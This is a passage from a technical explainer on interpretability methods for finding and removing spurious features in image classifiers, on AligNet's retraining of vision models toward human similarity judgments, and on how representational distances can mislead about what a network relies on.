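3. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links. If the maps form K groups with no links between them, K eigenvalues are zero. If the groups are almost separate, K eigenvalues are small and the next one is clearly larger, so this jump suggests how many clusters there are.
4. Assign the maps to clusters, plot them, and have a person look at examples from each cluster.

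SpRAy found four clusters for the horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on a horse and rider, and in another on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, with portrait pictures in one cluster and landscape pictures in the other. The tag presumably formed two clusters because its position differs between the two formats. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) object that SpRAy may miss an artefact (an unwanted cue such as a watermark) if its shape and position vary between pictures.

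The horse result only checks the method, because single heat maps had already revealed the tag. The aeroplane result is better evidence. The neural network that had passed the horse test needed square pictures, so the researchers padded the edges of non-square ones. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only when SpRAy showed that the aeroplane maps fell into very distinct clusters. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output.

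### Ranking the thousand classes of ImageNet

Inspecting the eigenvalues of 1,000 classes by hand is impractical, so Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy with a score, τ, that ranks the classes. To compute τ, they measure how far apart the cluster centres are relative to the spread within the clusters, then average the results over several numbers of clusters. A high τ suggests that the network recognises some pictures in the class for clearly different reasons from the rest.

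They applied this to VGG-16, a widely used image network trained on ImageNet. In the class "carton", the heat maps led them to two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right. In "garbage truck", a cluster of pictures shared a watermark. In "stole", the network relied on the heads of the mannequins wearing the stoles. "Laptop" had a striking score because many of its pictures show the same computer-drawn lid from the same angle, with different patterns on it.

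To test the ranking, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of an artefact. A few classes in the other two groups also had artefacts, including some of the lowest-scoring, but there the score was no better than chance at picking them out. Anders and colleagues had no independent list of artefacts, so the comparison also depends on their own judgement of what counts as one.

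The score can also pick out harmless clusters. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most separate clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. Only the third, which showed men's bare upper bodies, suggested a plausible fault. This cluster separated best in a middle layer of the network, whereas simple artefacts such as the laptop lid separated best at the pixel level. Running SpRAy on deeper layers therefore partly answers the objection about varying positions, but it gives the inspector more clusters to look through.

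SpRAy also misses some faults. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each time colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. The network trained with coloured 8s often mistook other digits in that colour for 8s, but its τ was close to zero. SpRAy would probably also miss a watermark that appears in every picture of a class, because all the heat maps would look alike and form no separate cluster.

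A simpler approach is to look for the artefact directly in the representations, without using heat maps. Anders and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one version, they added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane pictures. In another, they added it to 10% of all pictures and relabelled those as aeroplanes, which is how an attacker might plant a hidden trigger. They then looked for outliers along the direction in which the representations of the aeroplane class varied most. This identified the relabelled pictures perfectly but did hardly better than chance on the real aeroplanes with a patch.

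This is probably because only the patch justifies the label when a frog is labelled "aeroplane", so the patch must have a large effect on the frog's representation, whereas a real aeroplane with a patch still looks like an aeroplane. The experiment gives some reason to examine explanations as well as distances, but it tested only one direction in the representations, and the network classified only 49.1% of clean pictures correctly. Anders and colleagues tested SpRAy on different data, so they didn't show that it would have found this patch.

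### Finding units that resemble no other

Bykov and colleagues compare units instead of heat maps. They expect a unit that detects watermarks to behave differently from units that detect parts of animals or vehicles, and so to show up as an outlier in its layer. Their method, DORA, needs no training pictures, which is useful because many companies keep their training data secret.

DORA first generates several pictures that strongly activate each unit. It makes each one by adjusting random noise step by step to raise the unit's activation. Real photographs are easier to interpret, but they can mislead if the collection lacks what the unit detects. For example, one unit in CLIP responds to Star Wars, but ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures to reveal this.

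The distance between two units depends on how strongly each responds to the other's pictures. Let m_ij be the average activation of unit j on the pictures made for unit i. The two units then have the vectors

r_ij = (m_ii, m_ij) and r_ji = (m_ji, m_jj)

and their distance is

d = √((1 − cos(r_ij, r_ji)) / 2)

Bykov and colleagues call this the Extreme-Activation distance. Suppose two units each reach 10 on their own pictures. If each also reaches 8 on the other's, the vectors are (10, 8) and (8, 10), with a cosine of 0.98 and a distance of 0.11. If neither responds to the other's pictures at all, the vectors are at a right angle and the distance is 0.71. A second version uses the responses of every unit in the layer instead of only these two.

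Among the output units of ResNet18, a small image network, "zebra" and "lionfish" were close together when the distance was measured using real photographs. This is harmless because both animals have black and white stripes. "Broom" and "safe" were also close, but the photographs that excited both units had only a watermark in common. Both pairs look odd from the class names alone, and a person can tell which one is a fault by looking at the photographs but not from the distance.

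To find outliers, Bykov and colleagues used an algorithm that checks whether a unit is more isolated than its neighbours. They applied it to late layers of four networks, using synthetic pictures. The user chooses what share of units to flag, and they flagged 1% for the first three networks in the table and 0.25% for CLIP.

| Network | Units in the layer | Units flagged | Text detectors reported among them |
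|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | about 5 | 1 (Chinese) |
| MobileNetV2 | 1,280 | 13 | 4 (Chinese) |
| DenseNet121 | 1,024 | 10 | 1 (Chinese) |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 2,048 | 6 | none |

Raising the share of flagged units in DenseNet121 to 3.5%, or 35 units, also revealed a detector of Latin text. The strongest outlier in CLIP responded to white backgrounds, and the other five seemed to detect rare but natural things. Most flagged units were not reported as text detectors, and an inspector has to look at all of them.

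Bykov and colleagues confirmed the text detectors by adding random characters to photographs and comparing each unit's activations with and without them. The unit in ResNet18 had an AUC of 0.94, meaning that a photograph with Chinese characters activated it more strongly than one without in 94% of random pairings. Several of its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters.

This shows that the unit detects text but not that the network uses it to choose a label. The synthetic pictures made for this group of units provide some evidence that it does. ResNet18 mostly classified these pictures as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom". Other researchers had already linked cartons to Chinese watermarks, and Anders and colleagues found the same link in VGG-16. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, so the fault probably lies in that dataset's pictures.

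Text detectors can also remain after further training. Bykov and colleagues retrained DenseNet121 on chest X-rays, allowing all its weights to change. The AUC of the Latin text detector fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, and both of the network's text detectors were still outliers. This is a risk if the X-rays have printed marks, although a unit that still responds to text doesn't necessarily affect the diagnosis.

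Bykov and colleagues tested their distance in a controlled setting by training a network on 200 classes of photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then trying to identify the digits' output units as outliers. With the outlier algorithm used above, the version of the distance that compares responses across the whole layer had an AUC of 0.87, against 0.53 for ordinary correlation between activations. Averaged over five outlier algorithms, however, that version had an AUC of 0.76 and correlation had 0.80. Real artefacts are probably harder to find than these digits, because white digits on black differ far more from photographs than a watermarked carton does.

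DORA can only find artefacts that affect a few units. If a large share of a layer detected watermarks, none of those units would be unusual. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is also a problem, because the method averages its responses into one vector.

### Searching the units with words

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced SemanticLens, a method that gives each unit a position in the space of a second model, usually a version of CLIP. A researcher can then search for units by typing a word, which can turn up a watermark detector even if the layer is full of them.

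For each unit, SemanticLens collects the pictures that excite it most, about 30 in the ImageNet experiments, and crops them to the part that matters to the unit. The second model then encodes the crops, and their average becomes the unit's vector. Averaging reduces the influence of whatever else happens to be in the pictures. To search for a concept, SemanticLens encodes its name in the same space and ranks the units by

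cos(concept, unit) − cos(empty text, unit)

The second term corrects for a unit's similarity to any text at all. Dreyer and colleagues also use these vectors to compare two networks. For each unit in one network, they find the most similar unit in the other, then average the similarities.

SemanticLens was used to compare two versions of ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet. The version with less training had a single unit for mop-like textures, which it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The version with more training had a unit specific to the dog. Komondors and mops are unrelated in any word hierarchy, but they look alike, so the shared unit was hardly a sign of faulty data, and more training was enough to separate them.

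A search for "person" in the better-trained version found units for hijabs and dark skin. The network used the dark-skin unit to recognise steel drums, which could lead to unfair results. A search for "watermark" found units that respond to text printed over a picture. Dreyer and colleagues say earlier work found such units more or less by chance.

A search by word finds only what the researcher thinks to look for. SemanticLens therefore also lists the units that matter for a class but are no closer to any of the researcher's concepts than to an empty text. Inspecting this list by eye for the class "ox" revealed units for Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. All three often appear in the ox photographs, many of which show farmers ploughing. The network also sometimes ranked "ox" among its top answers for generated pictures without an ox.

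Dreyer and colleagues then listed valid features for 26 other classes and checked which units the network relied on. For every class, it used some background or unrelated features, such as snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". Whether each is a fault depends on where people use the network, because snow, for example, is a useful clue to a shovel in some places but misleading in others.

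The results also depend on the second model. In a study with more than 200 participants, Dreyer and colleagues found correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's judgments, including judgments of how similar two units' pictures were. The correlation for similarity varied with the version of CLIP. CLIP tends to miss details such as number and direction, so it may give almost the same vector to two units that differ only in these. A network can also use two units with similar vectors in different ways. As Dreyer and colleagues point out, the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that tells the two animals apart may use them differently. A cluster of units in this space shows what their pictures have in common, but the researcher still has to measure how the network uses each unit.

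In the most practical test, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on pictures of skin lesions to audit a VGG-16 network that distinguished melanoma from other skin conditions. They started with the signs in the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution), which doctors use to assess lesions, and added cues that earlier studies had found misleading. The network had units for some of the right signs, such as a blue-white veil and irregular streaks, but also for rulers, blue plasters and red skin. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more towards melanoma. A patient with a plaster near a melanoma might therefore get a false all-clear.

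All these experiments treat single units as the parts of a network, but a unit often responds to several things at once. Dreyer and colleagues say that their method would also work on features from sparse autoencoders. Researchers train these small networks to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, hoping that each feature will stand for one thing.

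### Removing an artefact after finding it

Once a cluster has revealed an artefact, Anders and colleagues offer two ways to repair the network. The first changes the training data. They add the artefact to pictures from every class, so that it no longer indicates any particular one, and continue the training. The other way changes the representation and needs no retraining. They train a linear classifier to tell representations with the artefact from those without it, which gives a direction v of length 1. They then replace each representation x with

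x′ = x − v (v · (x − z))

where z is the average representation of pictures without the artefact. This fixes the position along v and leaves everything at a right angle to v unchanged. As an invented example, let a carton have the representation (2, 5), where the first number stands for its box shape and the second for a watermark. If pictures without a watermark average (3, 0.2), the repaired representation is (2, 0.2).

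Ordinary test accuracy is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. The artefact also helps the network classify the test pictures, so accuracy should fall slightly after a successful repair, but it would also fall if the repair damaged the network. Anders and colleagues therefore added the artefact to all the test pictures, or added v to the pictures' representations, and checked whether the network still recognised the pictures. The table shows some of their results. The first row gives accuracy, and the others give average scores or probabilities.

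| Artefact and repair | Measure | Before adding the artefact | Artefact added, no repair | Artefact added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, retraining | accuracy | about 99% | as low as 10% | close to 99% |
| Mannequin heads in ImageNet, removing v | score of the correct class (highest class = 1) | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Plasters in skin pictures, removing v | probability of the correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
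| Shirt collars in photographs of faces, removing v | probability of "female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

Retraining on ImageNet gave mixed results. When Anders and colleagues pasted a jigsaw pattern onto every test picture, the network's accuracy collapsed, and retraining brought it back to about 50%. Retraining also clearly helped against the Chinese watermark on cartons, but it made little difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had hardly affected the original network. It did not visibly reduce accuracy on the original pictures.

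The last three rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because Anders and colleagues added v to the representations and then removed the same v, which almost guaranteed a good recovery. They acknowledge this and used heat maps to check what v stood for. In the skin pictures, v matched the plasters well in a late layer. In the face pictures, where the network had learned to associate collars with men, v also captured uncovered ears, and in one picture the repair removed a pearl necklace.

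Such a repair can also introduce new errors, as it did in the face network, which was 94.02% accurate beforehand. Removing v in a late layer corrected 8.4% of the network's errors on men and 3.1% of its errors on women, but it also made the network wrong on 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women it had previously got right. Because the network had been right far more often than wrong, the new errors outnumbered the corrections and overall accuracy fell.

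Dreyer and colleagues tested their melanoma network more strictly by pasting real rulers and plasters into clean pictures and giving others a reddish tint. They tried two repairs. The first switched off the 40 units, out of 512 in the penultimate layer, that they had linked to these artefacts. The second retrained the network without the affected pictures and with artificial artefacts added at random. Both slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

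Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to the artefacts. With the 40 units switched off, a reddish tint still lowered the accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. The network was presumably also detecting redness through units that respond most strongly to pictures of something else, and a search based on those pictures would miss them. A group of suspicious units can therefore reveal that a network relies on an artefact without including every unit that detects it.

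## The case for retraining a model so that its distances follow meaning

Repairing a network one artefact at a time only helps with faults that someone has already found. A more ambitious approach is to correct the distances themselves. On this view, a network that places lizards near ferns is defective even if it labels every lizard correctly, because people may later use its representations for other tasks or other kinds of pictures. Muttenthaler and colleagues make this case in the final version of their paper, published in *Nature* in November 2025. They argue that human knowledge forms a hierarchy, with spaniels grouped under dogs and dogs under animals, and that networks capture its lower levels much better than its upper ones. They think this probably contributes to the networks' failures on unfamiliar data. Their method, AligNet, retrains networks that are already trained so that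 they match human judgments of similarity.

### What training on labels leaves open

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy,

L = −log p_y

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. The slope of this loss determines how strongly training changes each score. It is p_y − 1 for the correct class and p_k for any other class k, so if a lizard picture gets the same probability for "fern" and "dog", training pushes both scores down equally hard.

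A classifier can still learn to represent lizards and dogs similarly, for example by using the same units to detect eyes and legs in both. But it may also use the same units to detect green texture in lizards and ferns, which would bring those two closer together. Cross-entropy can be equally low in either case, as long as the final layer can separate the classes.

If training continues long after the network labels all its training pictures correctly, the relations between classes tend to disappear. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. At the limit, all pictures of a class have the same representation. After one subtracts the overall average, the class means have equal lengths, and every pair of them has the same cosine, c. If the K means have length 1, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Because they add up to zero,

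c = −1 / (K − 1)

For 1,000 classes this cosine is about −0.001, which corresponds to almost a right angle. A lizard would then be exactly as far from a dog as from a fern or a fire engine.

Real classifiers only approach the limit in which all classes are equally far apart. The one that placed lizards near plants was ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and relates them to one another. Its representations have 768 dimensions, but 1,000 equidistant points need at least 999, so its 1,000 ImageNet classes can't all be equally far apart. If they were, the lizard would be no closer to the plants than to any other class. Muttenthaler and colleagues attribute the lizard's position to similar texture, colour or background, which cross-entropy gave the model no incentive to remove.

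### Measuring the mismatch at three levels

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), by two of the researchers behind AligNet, gives further examples. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat. Lampinen and Greff think the models rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. They also show a PCA plot of a classifier's representations in which a buffalo, a spider and grass lie close together. PCA plots can make distant points look close, so the odd-one-out result is the better example.

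To measure such mismatches, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a set of human judgments called Levels. They recruited 473 usable participants online, all between 18 and 50 and fluent in English. Each made 330 odd-one-out choices among ImageNet pictures, and five people saw each triplet, which makes about 30,000 triplets. There were three kinds:

- Class-boundary triplets have two pictures from one class and one from another.
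- Fine-grained triplets have three pictures from the same class.
- Coarse-grained triplets have three pictures from three different categories.

People took about 2.0 seconds for a typical class-boundary triplet, 3.1 for a fine-grained one and 3.3 for a coarse-grained one. The instructions let them judge by either meaning or appearance, so their answers don't depend on meaning alone.

The next table shows how often several models chose the same picture as the majority of the five people. The three classifiers learned from ImageNet labels. SigLIP is an image-text model similar to CLIP, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a multimodal language model from Google. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Random guessing would match the majority 33.3% of the time.

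| Model | Class-boundary | Fine-grained | Coarse-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, classifier, 22 million parameters | 92.2% | 51.3% | 40.1% |
| ViT-B, classifier, 87 million | 88.7% | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| ViT-L, classifier, 305 million | 93.7% | 40.8% | 35.5% |
| SigLIP | 82.0% | 53.4% | 46.9% |
| DINOv2 | 89.7% | 57.7% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| One person against the others | 89.2% | 65.9% | 61.9% |

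The classifiers separate classes about as reliably as people do but are close to guessing on coarse-grained triplets. This resembles neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, two pictures of the same class would coincide, so the network would always pick out the third picture in a class-boundary triplet. In fine-grained and coarse-grained triplets, all three distances would be equal, so it would have to guess. ViT-L comes closest to this pattern, and it scores below the smaller classifiers on both fine-grained and coarse-grained triplets. But Muttenthaler and colleagues did not measure collapse directly, and model size might lower these scores for another reason.

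Different labels alone do not seem to solve the problem. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested four older networks trained on Ecoset, a collection of photographs in 565 classes that its designers hoped would produce more human-like models. These networks scored between 42.7% and 45.9% on coarse-grained triplets. The researchers conclude that, in most settings, networks trained on Ecoset agree less with people than the same networks trained on ImageNet do. But in their results, the Ecoset version did better in six of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse-grained triplets.

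Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched the agreement among people on coarse-grained triplets, while the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0%. Both received the three pictures in sequence and answered in words, so their scores do not measure distances as the other scores do. Both models are now outdated, and their successors may well do better.

### Earlier attempts

AligNet builds on two earlier ideas. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* introduced gLocal, a linear transformation fitted to human odd-one-out choices and designed to leave each picture's nearest neighbours in place. Fu and colleagues instead trained vision models on human judgments about objects from the same category, which made the models better at finding similar pictures. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024)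 tested gLocal on an early version of Levels. It helped most on coarse-grained triplets, and classifiers trained on ImageNet gained the most. However, a linear transformation can only stretch, rotate or drop directions already in a representation, whereas AligNet changes the whole network.

### How AligNet works

AligNet uses the human choices in THINGS only to adjust a teacher model, which then labels a much larger set of pictures. The choices cover just 1,854 photographs, and Lampinen and Greff say that large vision models quickly overfit to so few pictures and forget much of what they had learned. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained DINOv1 (the predecessor of DINOv2) and SigLIP directly on these choices, one-shot accuracy on ImageNet (accuracy with a single labelled picture per class) fell below that of the original network in almost every run.

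The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. Its weights stay fixed, and AligNet adds a transformation of its output x,

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a matrix and b a shift. The similarity of pictures i and j is the dot product S′_ij = x′_i · x′_j. For a triplet, softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities, so the chance that the teacher picks pair (i, j) as the most similar is

q_ij = exp(S′_ij) / (exp(S′_ij) + exp(S′_ik) + exp(S′_jk))

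A single human choice doesn't show how divided people would be about a triplet. A separate statistical model, fitted to the training portion of THINGS, therefore estimates the probability p* that people would pick each pair. AligNet then chooses W and b to minimise

average over triplets of Σ p* log(p* / q) + λ ‖W − w̄I‖²

The first term, a sum over the three pairs in a triplet, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the teacher's probabilities equal the human ones and grows as the two differ more. In the second term, w̄ is the average of the diagonal entries of W, and I is the identity matrix. This term keeps W close to a uniform rescaling of the space, so that pictures mostly keep their nearest neighbours, and the constant λ sets its weight. The adjustment raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%.

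Next, the adjusted teacher encodes the 1.28 million training pictures of ImageNet, and k-means sorts them into 500 clusters. AligNet draws ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and records the teacher's three probabilities for each triplet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a cluster contains about two classes' worth of pictures on average, and the two pictures from the same cluster often show closely related things.

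In the last step, another network, the student, learns to reproduce these probabilities. Let T and S be the three similarities of a triplet in the teacher and in the student, σ the softmax function, θ the student's weights and θ₀ their values before retraining. AligNet minimises

average over triplets of KL(σ(T) ‖ σ(S / 100)) + λ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Dividing by 100 keeps one large dot product in the student from taking nearly all the probability. The second term penalises every change to the weights, so that the student keeps most of its existing abilities.

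Triplets with two close relatives can teach a student about broad categories. As an invented example, suppose a student places lizards too near ferns and too far from dogs. One triplet contains two lizards and a dog, and another contains the same two lizards and a fern. The table gives the probability that the two lizards are the most similar pair, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two pairs.

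| Third picture | Teacher | Student | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80% | 98% | 0.30 |
| Fern | 98% | 80% | 0.15 |

The teacher and student choose the same odd one out both times, so comparing only their choices would reveal no mistake. But their probabilities differ, and the student can reduce its loss by moving the lizards towards the dog and away from the fern.

Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained seven main student models this way: the three classifiers, DINOv1, DINOv2, a smaller SigLIP, and CapPa, which was trained to write captions. According to the Max Planck Society's press release *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this took several orders of magnitude less computing than training the networks from scratch.

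### Agreement with people after retraining

All seven students improved on coarse-grained triplets. Their scores ranged from 35.5% to 57.4% before retraining and from 65.7% to 68.6% after it, with ViT-L moving from the lowest score to the highest.

These scores are higher than the 61.9% agreement among people, but the two numbers measure different things. A model is scored against the majority choice. To measure human agreement, Muttenthaler and colleagues leave out each person in turn and compare that person's choice with the majority of the other four. Suppose four of five people choose the same picture and the fifth chooses another. Four people match and one doesn't, so human agreement is 80%, but a model that chooses the same picture as the four gets full credit. A model that always predicted the majority would score 100%, so human agreement is not a ceiling, and the higher scores don't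 mean that the students judge similarity better than people do.

Scores at the other two levels had less room to improve. Fine-grained scores ranged from 40.8% to 62.9% before retraining and from 58.9% to 62.9% after. DINOv1 had the highest score both times, and its score did not change. On class-boundary triplets, all seven students ended between 93.1% and 94.2%, including CapPa, which had started at 70.4%.

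The students' uncertainty also became more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the three pairs in a triplet and compared this with the time people took to answer. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterward. Training the students to match the teacher's probabilities instead of single choices may have helped, because those probabilities carry some information about how hard people find a triplet.

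After retraining, distances in ViT-B changed roughly in line with the category hierarchy. Relative to other distances, two pictures of the same narrow class (such as two golden retrievers) moved 1.73 standard deviations closer together. Pictures from different classes within a basic category (a poodle and a golden retriever) moved 1.51 standard deviations closer, and pictures that shared only a superordinate category (an owl and a poodle) moved 0.75 closer. Pictures from different superordinate categories (an owl and a truck) moved 0.40 further apart. The representations of lizards ended up closer to those of other animals.

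### What the human judgments contribute

Some of these improvements may come from the powerful image-text model that the students also learned from, rather than from human judgments. To separate the two effects, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the unadjusted teacher, which had not been fitted to THINGS, and called the resulting dataset UnaligNet. They also tried keeping the student's weights fixed and fitting only a linear map to THINGS, as they had done for the teacher. The table shows the results on coarse-grained triplets.

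| Student | Original | Linear map only | UnaligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1% | 46.3% | 58.8% | 67.1% |
| ViT-B | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 57.8% | 55.9% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

For the three classifiers, UnaligNet achieved about two thirds of AligNet's improvement without human similarity judgments. The unadjusted teacher scored 50.2%, lower than these students scored after learning from it, so the choice of triplets or the training procedure must also have helped. The human judgments made more difference for the other four networks. DINOv2 got worse with the unadjusted teacher, falling from 57.4% to 49.4%.

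For CapPa, DINOv2 and SigLIP, the linear map achieved most or all of the improvement on coarse-grained triplets without any retraining. Their representations must already have contained information about broad categories, but other features outweighed it in the distances. The map helped the classifiers much less, so they needed retraining. CapPa also did better with retraining than with the linear map at the other levels, scoring 60.2% rather than 53.1% on fine-grained triplets and 93.1% rather than 87.9% on class-boundary triplets.

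UnaligNet also unexpectedly moved ViT-B's representations of pictures from the same narrow class further apart relative to the rest, by 1.78 standard deviations, whereas AligNet brought them closer together. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked at the pairs on which the two versions disagreed most and suspected that UnaligNet responded more to colour and style, for instance by separating a colour photograph from a black-and-white one of the same object.

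They tested this with 49 people, who rated 200 pairs of pictures from the same class for similarity of content. AligNet had placed half of the pairs much closer together than UnaligNet had, and the reverse was true of the other half. Every participant gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet placed closer. The ratings correlated with AligNet's similarities at 0.64 and with UnaligNet's at −0.12, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the human judgments changed what the network treats as similar, even within a class. But participants were told to ignore superficial visual features, and the pairs were those on which the two networks' similarities differed most, so the difference on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

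### Whether the retrained networks generalise better

Muttenthaler and colleagues say that making a network's distances agree more closely with people's judgements also helps it generalise, such as when a picture of a lizard serves as an example of "animal". A rule based on distance will work badly there if ferns lie closer to the lizard than dogs do.

The researchers tested generalisation with one-shot classification, training linear probes for four networks on ten datasets, including images of birds, flowers and scenes. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2's accuracy on breeds of cats and dogs rose 2.7-fold.

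Most of this improvement does not depend on human judgments, however. UnaligNet's scores were much closer to AligNet's than the original scores were, and Muttenthaler and colleagues say that the gains come largely from the teacher and the method of distillation. AligNet kept a small but statistically significant advantage. The choice of triplets mattered more, since students did clearly worse when the three pictures came from ImageNet at random. They did just as well when ImageNet's own labels replaced the clusters.

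The next test was BREEDS, which measures how well a classifier recognises new kinds of a familiar category. A classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to identify poodles and German shepherds. AligNet improved every network on all four BREEDS datasets, and the weakest networks gained the most. The larger ImageNet classifiers did worse than the smaller ones before retraining but better afterwards.

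The best evidence that human judgments contributed to this comes from the teacher. When Muttenthaler and colleagues retrained the original SigLIP teacher on AligNet, it also improved on BREEDS, although it could not have learned from a more powerful network. Some students even did better than the teacher on one of the four datasets. But BREEDS and AligNet both take their pictures from ImageNet, so the ten million triplets can include the breeds that are supposed to be new, with teacher probabilities that mark them as similar to the familiar ones. A ViT-B with random initial weights, trained only on AligNet, did about as well as the other students on two of the datasets, which suggests that BREEDS tests something very close to what AligNet teaches. The same network reached only about 27% on ImageNet with one labelled picture per class, compared with 56% for SigLIP, so human-like distances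 can't replace ordinary training.

ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify but people find easier. AligNet raised accuracy on it by 5.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 9.5. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe this as comparable to the best methods designed to make networks robust, but that depends on which method AligNet is compared with. The retrained ViT-B classified 15.2% of the photographs correctly. A network of the same size got 8.8% after adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures, but 37.4% after training with MAE and 50.0% with CLIP. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that AligNet can be combined with such methods, and the retrained SigLIP reached 37.0%.

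They report no UnaligNet scores for BREEDS or ImageNet-A, so the results show that the whole procedure makes networks more robust, but not how much of this comes from making them more human-like. Other studies have examined the link between human-likeness and robustness using different models and human data.

Retraining may help newer networks less. SigLIP 2 started from higher scores than SigLIP and still improved in most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but on variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-A, AligNet made little difference to its accuracy or lowered it. The original SigLIP also got slightly worse on blurred or noisy pictures and on drawings and sculptures. The Max Planck Society therefore overstates the result when it says that the retrained models "exhibit no loss in performance".

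### Limits of the human standard

On an older set of similarity ratings within single categories, AligNet clearly improved agreement with people for animals and cars, but for fruits, furniture and vegetables it was hard to tell apart from the alternatives. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains more animals and vehicles. If so, the teacher's judgments are least reliable for the objects that people in the original study rarely compared, and generating more triplets would not correct this.

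The method also assigns one fixed similarity to each pair of pictures, whereas people's judgments depend on context. A lizard and a fern may belong together when someone is choosing plants and animals for a terrarium, but not when they are sorting living things into a textbook's chapters. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context or more complex relations, and that concepts may vary between individuals and cultures.

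They add that human judgment has flaws and contradictions, so perfect agreement with people may not be desirable in a technical system. For example, a skin specialist's classifier might need to separate two lesions that most people would call alike. The penalties on W and on the student's weights limit how far AligNet can erase such distinctions, but they apply equally to useful and spurious ones.

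Muttenthaler and colleagues expect similar problems outside vision. Language models learn mainly to distinguish likely next words from one another, and this training does little to directly teach them how the unlikely words are related. The researchers suggest that the same kind of retraining could help language models, but they tested it only on pictures.

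## The case that similarity structure misleads about how a model works

The distances between a network's representations may be a poor guide to how it does its task, although AligNet is designed to correct them. They mostly reflect which features vary most across the representations, and how much a feature varies can differ greatly from how much it influences the labels the network assigns. A lizard may therefore lie close to a fern because greenery accounts for much of the variation, even if the network has no trouble telling animals from plants.

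The most direct evidence that similarity structure misleads about how a model works comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). Lampinen also co-authored AligNet, so the two views don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

### Two features that a network learns equally well

Lampinen and colleagues wanted to see how a network represents two features that matter equally to its task. They trained a small four-layer network to answer two yes/no questions about lists of 32 ones and zeros. The easy question was whether one particular entry was 1. The hard question was whether the sum of four other entries was odd, so changing any one of those four changed the answer. The remaining 27 entries were noise.

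The trained network answered both questions perfectly on new lists. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variance in the penultimate layer each feature explained. With φ for the representation (after subtracting the average), f for the value of the feature and Wf for the best linear prediction of φ from f, the share is

R² = 1 − (average of ‖Wf − φ‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²)

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on what such results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

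These shares largely determine the distances. Suppose the total variance is 1, the easy feature contributes 0.5 and the hard one 0.05, and the contributions add up. If a yes/no feature is present in half the inputs and contributes v to the variance, a difference in it adds 4v to the squared distance between two inputs. That is 2.0 for the easy feature and 0.2 for the hard one, on top of an average of 0.9 from everything else. Two lists with the same easy answer and different hard answers therefore have an average squared distance of 1.1, compared with 2.9 for two lists with the same hard answer and different easy answers. Someone looking for unexpected clusters would find lists with opposite hard answers close together and might conclude that the network confuses them, although it never does.

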